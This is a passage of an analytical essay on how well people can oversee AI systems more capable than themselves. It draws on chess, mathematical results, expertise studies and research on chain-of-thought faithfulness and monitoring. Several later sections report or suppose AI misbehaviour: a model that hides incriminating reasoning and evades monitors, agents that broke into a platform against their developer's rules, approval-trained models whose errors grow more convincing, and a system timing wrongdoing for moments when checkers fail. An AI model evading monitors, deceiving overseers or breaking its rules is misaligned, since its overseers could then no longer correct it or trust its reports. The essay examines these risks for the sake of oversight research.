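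Research on another chess program gives some reason to expect this. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but this fell to 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from late layers of AlphaZero, where the concepts may be just as far from human ones.

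A player who wants to win more games may not care whether he and AlphaZero share a concept, but it would matter to someone who wanted to predict how AlphaZero would play in a very different position.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

In mathematics, a reader can often check that an answer is right without asking the system that produced it. The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squashes space around a point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends points that are very close together to different places. The conjecture said that such a map must be reversible everywhere, so that no two points, however far apart, could end up in the same place.

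In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. He did so in a social media post that Monash Lens quotes in its headline: "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx". The counterexample takes three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and returns three others:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
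- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so it would be reversible if the conjecture were true. But it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A school pupil can check the first coordinate of the result for the second point. There, *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. The first formula then gives −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4.

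The determinant takes longer by hand, but a computer can calculate it at once. The mathematics blog Quantum Calculus published a few lines of code to do this. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the example with Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Their entry is dated 20 July, the day they give for Alpöge's announcement, and they note that others published checks in Lean, a similar program, the same day.

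These checks settled the question, but the example still looked like an extraordinary coincidence. The mathematician Terence Tao made this point a day later in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. A determinant of this kind could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which had to vanish (Tao's post gives 1,299, but its formula gives 1,329). A general formula of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded that a brute-force search was unlikely to find such an example.

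Other mathematicians had already begun to explain the example geometrically, and Tao set out to retell their explanation with as few "miracles" as possible. He started from the multiplication of polynomials. The cubic *t*³ − 6*t*² + 11*t* − 6 is the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways:

- (*t* − 1)(*t*² − 5*t* + 6)
- (*t* − 2)(*t*² − 4*t* + 3)
- (*t* − 3)(*t*² − 3*t* + 2)

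Someone who sees only the cubic cannot tell which pair produced it, so multiplication is not reversible globally. But if she knows that the linear factor was close to *t* − 1, she can recover the pair. A slight change to the cubic moves its three roots only slightly from 1, 2 and 3, so she can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally, and a counterexample needs both properties. This also explains why three points end up in the same place.

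A linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them, but the map acts on three numbers, so Tao set two quantities equal to 1. One is a coefficient of the cubic, and the other would be zero if the two factors shared a root. The pairs that meet both conditions form a three-dimensional set, and a change of variables turns that set into ordinary three-dimensional space. Writing multiplication in the new variables gives Alpöge's map, apart from trivial adjustments.

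Tao could verify that this last step works, but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. He also said he had discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations.

People can explain the same example to different depths. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complained that the AI gave no explanation. They showed that some simple properties account for which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the formulas, but they didn't explain the numbers in front of those combinations. Tao's construction also produces the numbers, which follow from the change of variables.

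### An algorithm that people rewrote

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The usual method takes about *n*² steps, and decades of research had produced only slight improvements. Finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* places in a network takes about *n*³ steps. Computer scientists had shown that many other problems were at least as hard as these two, and had worked on the assumption that neither could be solved substantially faster.

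*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions. The new methods take about *n* to the power 1.9992 steps for 3SUM and *n* to the power 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM method cuts the work by only about 1 per cent, and it has so much fixed overhead that it may never be practical. The result is valuable mainly for what it reveals about the problems.

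An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic methods whose security depended on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, in a session of 16 million tokens without human input. Anthropic showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026.

The two researchers kept the central algorithm but presented it differently. They replaced the model's route from that algorithm to the famous problems with one that other researchers had already published, and they worked out further consequences. With Claude's help, they also found slightly faster but much more complicated versions, which they left out, giving up a little speed to make the work easier for readers to follow.

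Later in October, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, published a simpler proof with weaker exponents. They too had help from AI, including a large group of agents that explored possible simplifications. Their version makes the main trick easier to see. The algorithm has to compute selected entries of a large table, where each entry is a sum of products such as *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂. Doing this directly takes two multiplications. The trick uses seven:

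(*x*₁ + *p*₁)(*y*₁ + *q*₁) + (*x*₂ − *p*₁)*y*₁
+ (*x*₁ + *p*₂)(*y*₂ + *q*₂) + (*x*₂ − *p*₂)*y*₂
+ *x*₁(*y*₃ − *q*₁ − *q*₂) + *x*₂*y*₃
− (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃)
= *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂

For example, 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 is 23. If every *x* and *y* is 1, the six added products are 15, −1, 24, −2, −8 and 1, which total 29. Subtracting the other product, 6, gives 23.

The trick replaces two multiplications with seven, but the *x* and *y* values cancel out whatever they are, so Karingula and Lovett can choose them to make each of the six added products help compute many other entries. If each added product is used for 81 entries, computing an entry takes one product of its own and, on average, 6/81 of a shared product, or about 1.07 multiplications instead of two. The algorithm applies the trick repeatedly to smaller blocks of the table and skips any product that isn't used for the requested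 entries.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had previously tried and failed to skip unneeded work in this way using other formulas. They can now explain that this formula works because each product uses few numbers and is used to compute many entries. They also know that the idea works only if one side of the problem is much smaller than the others, and that it does not help with some related questions, such as whether any three of *n* points in a plane lie on a line. Someone who had only the program and a guarantee that it was fast and correct would not know why it works or where the idea stops working.

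### Certainty without insight

After the two researchers finished their paper, Anthropic used an internal model to write formal proofs of the main results in Lean. A formal proof gives the statement and every step of the argument in a precise language, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules. A reader who trusts the program doesn't have to trust the author or follow the argument.

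Lean played a larger part in a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had proved that the equations can "blow up", meaning that a fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and according to Scientific American, such a check almost guarantees that a proof is correct.

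After the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning about a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. The dispute affects who deserves credit, but nobody has to resolve it before accepting the theorem. Someone relying on a mechanic's word, by contrast, would have good reason to care about an accusation of dishonesty against the mechanic.

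A formal proof can be almost perfectly verifiable but barely legible. The Jacobian counterexample, for instance, can be verified in two ways. A program can multiply out the determinant and find that all 1,329 unwanted terms vanish, or a mathematician can show that the map amounts to multiplying polynomials, which must be locally reversible. Both arguments could pass a proof checker, but only the second gives a reason that might apply to another problem. The conjecture was still open for maps of two numbers when Tao wrote his post. Knowing that 1,329 terms vanish in three dimensions doesn't help with that case, but the multiplication argument at least suggests something to try.

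A formal proof is a good substitute for an explanation if the reader only wants to rely on the result. An engineer can use a certified algorithm, and a mathematician can use a certified theorem as a step in another proof, without knowing why either is true. The proof helps much less if the reader wants to adapt the method, judge what else it might solve, or teach it.

Formal proofs also let a system avoid the legibility tax seen in Kirchner and colleagues' prover, because the system doesn't have to write for weak readers. A proof checker doesn't reward an argument for sounding convincing, so the system gains nothing from fluent mistakes. Clarity isn't rewarded either, unless developers reward it separately.

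### Checking what the proof is a proof of

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people intended. A checker can establish that a proof supports the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the famous conjecture. Small omissions can change a question completely:

- The Jacobian conjecture applies to ordinary numbers and other number systems in which adding 1 to itself never gives 0. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the map *x* − *x*² has the derivative 1 − 2*x*, which is simply 1, yet it sends both 0 and 1 to 0. A formal statement that left out the condition would have this trivial counterexample.
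- The 3SUM result depends on what counts as one step. If a definition let a computer multiply numbers of any length in a single step, a program could pack a great deal of work into one multiplication and appear faster than it is.
- A statement about fluids has to require that the fluid starts out moving smoothly and with finite energy. Otherwise a blow-up could come from an unrealistic starting point.

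In each case, the checker would correctly accept a proof of something nobody had asked about. The librarians Taylor interviewed faced a similar problem when a reader made a precise request for the wrong thing.

Ramos and colleagues partly addressed this problem for the Jacobian counterexample. Besides verifying the calculation, they had Isabelle prove that their formal version of the Jacobian had the correct entries. Proofs like this reduce the risk, but adding more of them cannot remove it, because somebody still has to understand what the last definition means.

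Readers also need to know how much of a paper a certificate covers. The Lean proofs for Alman and Vassilevska Williams' paper include the algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths with whole numbers. The paper does not list its results for arbitrary real numbers among the certified ones, so readers have to rely on the written argument for those.

Formal checking helps so much because reading a formal statement usually takes far less time than reading its proof. But noticing a missing condition in the statement takes an expert. A layperson who receives a certified proof that a fluid can blow up has a guarantee that the proof is valid, but can't understand the formal statement well enough to check what was proved.

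### Why experts could follow what they had not found

The learners in these cases were already close to the limits of human knowledge. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because AlphaZero's ideas might lie just beyond what such players could find alone but could learn with help. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had spent years on the kind of method the model used, and could recognise the one idea they lacked when they saw it.

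The gap therefore seems to have been mainly in finding the ideas rather than in following them. Another result from 2026 also supports this: an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematicians who verified the proof were struck by the model's patience. Most experts had believed the conjecture and tried to prove it. Even the few who looked for a counterexample were unlikely to pursue such a tedious construction without any sign that it would work. But the mathematicians who were given the proof could check it, and one of them, Will Sawin, improved on it.

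The board-game player who could not follow her friend's argument had the opposite difficulty, because seeing the answer did not help her. None of these cases shows that people can overcome that kind of gap. They are also a biased sample, since experts could not digest an idea or simplify a proof that none of them could follow. The researchers who studied AlphaZero discarded any concept that a weaker network could not learn.

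The checks varied in how much skill they took. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), discussing mathematics teaching, distinguishes easy but limited checks from those that require almost as much competence as doing the work. Evaluating Alpöge's formulas at three points is easy, while checking the model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture took a group of specialists. Lay readers of a model's reasoning often have no easy check.

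Chess has no test as decisive as checking a proof. A grandmaster can play through AlphaZero's continuation and judge the resulting position, but if that position is complicated, he may misjudge it too. His best reason to accept the move is AlphaZero's record of beating strong opponents, the kind of evidence Goldman thought most useful to novices. The mathematicians did not need such a record. Anthropic had offered Alman and Vassilevska Williams compensation, which might make a reader doubt an ordinary endorsement, but anyone with the training can check their proof. Outside experts saw only an edited version of the reasoning behind the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, but they could still verify the proof.

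Mathematicians could also take as long as they liked. Tao's account appeared within a day of the counterexample, while Alman and Vassilevska Williams spent several weeks on theirs. The grandmasters had a fixed time and could see only the continuations the researchers gave them. Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more if they could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replied. A player could then find out why his preferred move fails, which a list of correct moves does not show.

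## What the cases predict for human oversight of AI, and where the comparison fails

The grandmasters and mathematicians were near the limits of human knowledge in their fields, and the mathematicians could check what they read. Many people who oversee AI systems will have neither advantage. The table compares all nine cases on the four steps of the driver's visit to the garage: stating the problem, estimating what the recipient knows, taking up the answer and judging it.

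| Case | Kind and size of gap | Step that failed | Quick feedback? | Shared interests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song tappers and telephone experts | One tune, or years of practice | Estimating what others knew | No | Yes |
| Experts and novices sorting New York postcards | Names of landmarks; small | None for long | Yes, within seconds | Yes |
| Tutors and pupils | A few years of study; moderate | Estimating what pupils believed | Pupils replied, but often misleadingly | Yes |
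| Pairs of observers | Accuracy of eyesight; sometimes more than twofold | Judging whose answer to follow | Usually, after each trial | Yes |
| Leaders and their groups | Intelligence; rarely over 30 IQ points among the managers | Unclear | No | Partly |
| Patients and chatbots | Medical knowledge; large | Stating the problem, taking up the answer and judging it | No | Mostly |
| Readers of models' reasoning | Ability on test questions; small to large | Judging the answer | No | Not where training rewarded approval |
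| Judges of AI debates | Information or reasoning skill; moderate to large | Judging the answer | No | No, since one side usually argued for a wrong answer |
| Grandmasters and mathematicians | Finding new ideas; large | Taking up some of the chess ideas | Yes in mathematics, partly in chess | Hardly mattered for proofs |

The size of the gap is a poor predictor of the outcome. Grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero, which is stronger than any human player, while biology students misjudged pupils only a few years behind them. Feedback is more useful for predicting the outcome, since people did well when a mistake showed up quickly, as in a row of postcards or a faulty proof. But the postcard sorters also had pictures to point at and no reason to mislead each other, so it is unclear from these cases which condition mattered most. Feedback was not enough for the pairs of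 observers, who usually lost accuracy when one partner was much weaker.

Only one row of the table concerns general intelligence, and the studies in it did not measure understanding. Any prediction about AI systems more intelligent than their overseers therefore rests mainly on evidence about gaps in information and training.

### Five predictions

Support for a prediction counts as strong here if several controlled studies agree and some of them involve people using AI systems. It counts as moderate if there are few such studies or the setting only partly resembles oversight, and as weak if the evidence comes mostly from human experts or from models used in place of people.

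If AI systems are like human experts, they would probably pitch their explanations too high. The evidence for this is weak. In one study, the more capable models rated exam questions as easier than students found them. In another, small models tended to get less help from the reasoning of more accurate models than from that of less accurate ones. But neither study tested explanations written for a person, and a chatbot will simplify its answer as often as the user asks. Explanations that are easy to follow but wrong may be a greater danger than ones that are too advanced.

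People will probably leave out relevant facts when they describe a problem to an AI system. The evidence for this is strong for patients, since chatbots named a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they had the full case. It is moderate for overseers, because they usually know their own field better than patients know medicine. Still, someone instructing an AI agent cannot list everything she would object to, since some objections will occur to her only when she sees the result. The problem should shrink as systems learn to ask better questions.

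The cases predict that confidence will rise faster than accuracy, and the evidence for this is strong. People who questioned a single AI consultant became much more confident but no more accurate, and freelancers who researched a model's answers grew surer of the wrong ones too. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among students and staff at a German university, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT daily by the end of the study. Their accuracy on four mathematics problems fell from 95.2 per cent on the simplest to 47.8 per cent on the most complex. On the most complex problem, their belief in their answers exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. The study adds little to the experimental evidence, because its final survey had only 23 participants and no group without AI, and people may be just as overconfident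 about hard problems when they work alone.

We should expect a person and a stronger AI system to make worse decisions together than the system would alone. The evidence for this is strong when people choose between options and the measure is average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues found this loss both in older experiments and in their update on generative AI. The evidence is much weaker as an argument for removing the person, because the person and the system can make different mistakes that cancel out, as they did in the diagnoses that the Max Planck Society describes.

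That benefit disappears if the mistakes are the same. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) builds this into a formal model, in which a high correlation between a person's errors and an AI system's means that the two share blind spots. One cause, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), is that people and AI systems may rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. The formula for observers who share only their confidence can be extended to show how much this matters. If the partners' errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

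*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √(2 + 2ρ)

If two partners' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weaker partner needs at least 73 per cent of the stronger one's sensitivity to improve their joint result, compared with 41 per cent if their errors are uncorrelated. An overseer who learned her subject from the same textbooks as the model may share some of its errors, and so be less useful than her test scores suggest.

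Finally, oversight should succeed where checks are easy. The evidence for this is strong, though the prediction is partly true by definition, since an easy and conclusive check is a form of successful oversight. The studies also show that such checks can work across a very large capability gap. Anyone can evaluate the Jacobian counterexample at three points, and a weak judge of a program can work through the one input on which a critic says it fails. However, the check has to bear on the conclusion. Looking up words from a Lojban translation, for example, does not help if they are the wrong words to check.

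### Advantages that a driver does not have

These predictions treat an AI system as a kind of human expert, but it differs from one in several ways, some of which help the overseer.

Models learn from text written by people at every level, including beginners' questions on internet forums and patients' accounts of their symptoms. A surgeon explaining an operation can draw only on her memory of being a student and on the patients she has met. A model should therefore be better able than she is to judge what a novice will find hard. So far, models have made limited use of this advantage. Telling them to act as weak students changed little, but further training to imitate students helped, so they may have the knowledge but need more than a short instruction to use it.

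An overseer can also question a model for as long as she likes. A driver who asked his mechanic to explain the crank sensor ten times would annoy her, embarrass himself and run out of time. Because a model can start afresh with no memory of its last answer, the overseer can test the reasons it gives by changing the case. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes such a test. Suppose an AI system rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's short employment history as the deciding factor. The overseer submits the same application with a longer history. If the system rejects it again, the history was not decisive. A human loan officer would remember the first application and might change her answer to match what she had said.

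This favours the overseer, but only for factors she thinks to vary. If the system was reacting to the applicant's postcode and never mentioned it, she has no particular reason to change the postcode.

An overseer can ask many copies of a model the same question and compare their answers, although ten copies that share a false belief provide little more evidence than one. Copying can also make mistakes more harmful, because a bad mechanic harms only her own customers, while a flaw in a widely used model affects everyone who relies on it.

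AI systems leave more records than people do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026), which considers how automating AI research affects oversight, points out that logs and intermediate outputs make a system's work easier to audit than a person's. It adds that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents but neither practical nor acceptable for human researchers. The records help only if someone has time to read them, and automated researchers also produce more work to review.

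Researchers can look inside a model, as they did when they extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, but nobody can look inside a mechanic's head to see why she blames the sensor. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal activity into words at each step of its written reasoning. They then train a classifier on features of this account to detect where the written reasoning departs from the model's computation.

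Internal evidence may be the overseer's greatest advantage in the long run, but it does not always help with her decision. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports two case studies on openly available models. One, about security flaws in software, found internal signals that influenced the models' behaviour, yet a monitor that had the reference answer still did no better than always giving the more common verdict. In the other, about hints from an authority, a monitor could tell when a hint had changed an answer, but seven analyses of the models' internals did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

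### Uneven abilities and training to please

Human skills come in a fairly predictable order. A mechanic who can rebuild a gearbox can also change a tyre. AI systems' abilities are less regular, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls the boundary of those abilities "jagged". In the medical trial, a chatbot directed a British patient to the Australian emergency line, a mistake few people with its medical knowledge would make.

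Unevenness in a system's abilities gives the overseer a chance to contribute, because she may know more than the system about part of the task even when it is better overall. She may know, for instance, that a supplier is unreliable or that a rule changed last week. But when abilities do not follow the usual order, the system's record on one kind of problem is also a weaker guide to how it will do on the next. Unevenness therefore probably helps an overseer who knows where the system is weak and harms one who has to guess.

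Training to please is a clearer disadvantage for the overseer. Human experts also learn to tell clients what they want to hear, but they learn it slowly, and professional rules and reputations discourage them from going too far. Developers can train a model directly on people's approval. When researchers did this, the model's wrong answers became more convincing, but its accuracy barely improved. A human expert who is much better than her client may also be more convincing when she is wrong, but nobody has optimised her answers for the client's approval.

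### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

An overseer who reads a system's reasons usually assumes that those reasons produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if this is true. In 2025, Anthropic distinguished faithfulness from legibility, since a reader may understand every word of an explanation that does not describe how the model reached its answer.

People are not fully reliable at explaining their own judgements either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people rely on a general theory about what usually causes such behaviour. They will be right if the real cause is obvious and plausible, and wrong otherwise. In one experiment the paper reviews, people wrote essays against their own opinions and moved towards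 the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the old one.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) studied the question in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, with experiments on what they call choice blindness. University of Central Florida's *Thinking and Intelligence* describes one in which 120 students chose between photographs of women and then explained their choice. On some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the student had rejected. Students noticed 13 per cent of these switches at once and about another 10 per cent later. In the remaining cases, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

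More recent work gives more favorable evidence about human self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had Americans make 100 choices between homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, and then report how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the actual choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, far above the 0.44 that 147 decision scientists and other specialists had predicted. It was lower, at 0.57, for choices between films. Other people who saw all the choices and were paid for accuracy guessed the weights less well, which suggests that the choosers had some private knowledge of their own reasons. People who had considered only one feature raised the correlations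 for homes, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a similar test on language models. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary characters, each with five randomly generated preferences, and never showed the models the preferences as numbers. They then asked the models how much weight each feature carried in their choices.

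| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Model before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model that had learned them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

(The figures are correlations between the weights that the models reported and the weights that guided their choices.)

The original versions of the models did no better than chance or barely better, so the models were not simply guessing what most people would want. After training, they scored close to the people who chose homes. The comparison is rough because Morris and his co-authors calculated a correlation for each person and averaged the results, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled all the weights.

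 The models are also old, and weighing five features is much simpler than most of the work an overseer has to judge.

Leading models now usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. How often this misrepresents the real reasons for the answer depends on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions and found rates from 0.04 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 2.17 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sometimes switched arguments between logically equivalent questions about geography. Other researchers slipped a hint into the prompt, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) reports that reasoning models disclosed using such hints less than 20 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible because the second covers only cases in which something other than the stated argument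 influenced the answer, which are the cases an overseer most needs to know about.

Jia and Mu tested whether the written steps affect the answer at all. For questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly, they corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue.

| Type of question | Accuracy before the change | Corrupted step led to a wrong answer |
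|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On easy questions, the model usually reached the right answer whatever its written reasoning said. The researchers changed numbers in the arithmetic tasks and statements in the others, and this difference could have distorted the comparison. However, changing numbers in harder arithmetic led to a wrong answer 64.5 per cent of the time. A model's written reasoning therefore seems to matter most on tasks the model finds difficult. If this holds for larger models, an overseer will learn less from the reasoning as models improve and find more tasks easy.

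Even when a step matters, a reader may not be able to tell. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance as its advantage:

advantage = chance of reaching the final answer with the step − chance without it

They estimated both chances by letting small models finish the solution many times from each point. In one geometry solution, two steps mentioned a possible error. They looked equally important in the text, but one changed nothing, while the other raised the chance of the model's final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. AI judges that read the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but far less well than the data allowed. A judge trained for the task did much better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer than on correct ones.

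Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for using written reasoning to supervise a model:

- the model needs to write its reasoning out in order to do complex tasks;
- people can read the text;
- the text matches what the model computes;
- the monitor catches harmful behaviour that appears in it;
- reading it reveals more than watching the model's actions would.

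Several of these are becoming less secure. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. OpenAI based these findings mostly on tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and it also found the model better behaved overall. Davies and Bearman add that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and that Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible and informative. They also warn that developers who penalise a model for what it writes may teach it to hide bad intentions without changing its behaviour.

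Human experts also give reasons that did not drive their decisions, so unfaithful explanations alone do not make AI systems harder to oversee than people. The greater worry is that the newest models may reveal less of their reasoning in writing than earlier ones did. If so, overseers will have to rely more on internal inspection and on retesting models in ways they could never retest a person.

### Experts whose clients cannot judge the work

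The driver also worries that his mechanic may know the sensor works and still want to sell him a new one. Economists call services like hers credence goods. *Irrelevance of personalized pricing under strategic market segmentation* (2023) defines these as goods whose quality or suitability clients find hard to judge even after using them, and gives medical services, car repairs and financial advice as examples.

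Under the right rules, clients in these markets can get honest service even from experts who are not honest people. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), a study of generative AI in such markets, sets out what economic theory predicts when purely self-interested experts compete on price. Suppose a minor repair costs a mechanic 2 and a major one 6, and half of all cars need the minor repair while the other half need the major one.

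| What the customer can rely on | Predicted price | What the mechanic does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 for any car | Always does the minor repair |
| Seeing which repair she did | 3 for minor, 7 for major | Does the repair the car needs |
| A guarantee that she fixes the fault | 5 for any car | Fixes every car, but overcharges when the fault is minor |

She earns 1 on average in every row. In the second row she earns 1 from either repair, so she gains nothing by lying about which one the car needs.

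An overseer of an AI system might hope to copy this arrangement by rewarding answers in training only for being right. But someone has to know which answer is right, just as the guarantee in the third row requires someone to know whether the fault is gone. Economists also assume they know what the mechanic wants. A price can remove her reason to lie because she cares about money, but training may leave an AI system with aims that its developers did not choose and cannot directly observe. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that AI agents can act against their developer's rules. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has said its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

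A conflict of interest would worsen most of the problems predicted above. The New York experts, the tutors, the tangram directors and the people who explained the Jacobian counterexample all wanted their partners to understand. An explainer who wants the recipient to misunderstand can exploit every weakness those cases revealed, from nods that don't show understanding to clear explanations that discourage checking.

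### When overseers lose practice

The gap between an overseer and an AI system changes over time. The system improves, and people who rely on it may lose the skill they need to check it.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses both human reviewers and an automated checker to find errors. Reviewers lose skill unless the organisation pays for practice and training. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of sound work, its chance of detecting an error is:

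detection = Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

Here *K* is the reviewers' skill, *G* is the evidence from the checker, and 0.25 represents what people would notice without special training. Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given point. When the checker fails, *G* falls to zero. The organisation chooses to maintain the level of skill that minimises its total expected cost, including all the harm from missed errors.

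| Evidence from the checker (*G*) | Reviewers' skill (*K*) | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, human skill prevents so few errors from day to day that the organisation stops paying for routine practice. When the checker fails, the human reviewers catch little more than untrained people would. These results come from a simulation whose parameters the researchers chose, so they show how the problem could arise, not how large it is in practice.

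The organisation in the last row has not made a mistake by its own standard, because over a long history that includes checker failures it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the organisation with the weakest checker. But its policy is dangerous if errors cluster when the checker is down. An AI system that wanted to get something past its overseers would act then, when they would miss 78.5 per cent of errors.

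Retraining reviewers after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. If reviewers lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, an organisation that needs a skill level of 1 throughout must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. It can also respond to a failure by tolerating more false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent would lift detection in the last row from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, but would also delay a good deal of sound work.

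The closest real evidence comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so the fall may reflect lost skill, less effort or different patients. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and testing their unaided detection over time, which would help separate these explanations.

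Some industries already require practice. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Reactor operators have to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass an annual test. An organisation that oversees AI could do something similar by planting errors in verified work and checking whether reviewers find them unaided, though this would test only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

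AI research itself may face this problem. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much people achieve. They suggest that automation could widen the gap by giving researchers more work to review while depriving them of the detailed knowledge that comes from writing the code themselves. It could also narrow the gap if researchers spent the time they saved on oversight, or if AI systems made fewer errors than people do.

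### Gaps larger than any between people

The people in each human case in the table have a lot in common. A grandmaster and a beginner, for example, have similar memory and senses, and both grew up among other people. Nobody has observed a conversation between minds that differ in general ability by much more than humans do, so any forecast about such a conversation extrapolates beyond the data.

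On the pessimistic reading, oversight fails once the gap is wide enough, however patient both sides are, just as explanation failed with the board-game player. An advanced system's reasons may depend on layers of concepts that the overseer lacks. She could then neither state the problem in the right terms nor tell a sound explanation from one that only seemed sound, so her approval would add no assurance beyond the system's own. Estimates from games between language models are consistent with this reading, since the chance of successful oversight fell as the gap grew in every game tested.

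On an optimistic reading, overseers do not need to follow everything an AI does. Chan and colleagues compare AI tools for oversight to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in a processor's elementary instructions. The software still does roughly what they intended, although few of them could follow those instructions line by line. Mathematicians likewise accept a million-step proof if they trust the checker and understand the theorem. If people can state precisely what they want and reliably test for it, they may be able to supervise a system whose reasoning is far beyond them.

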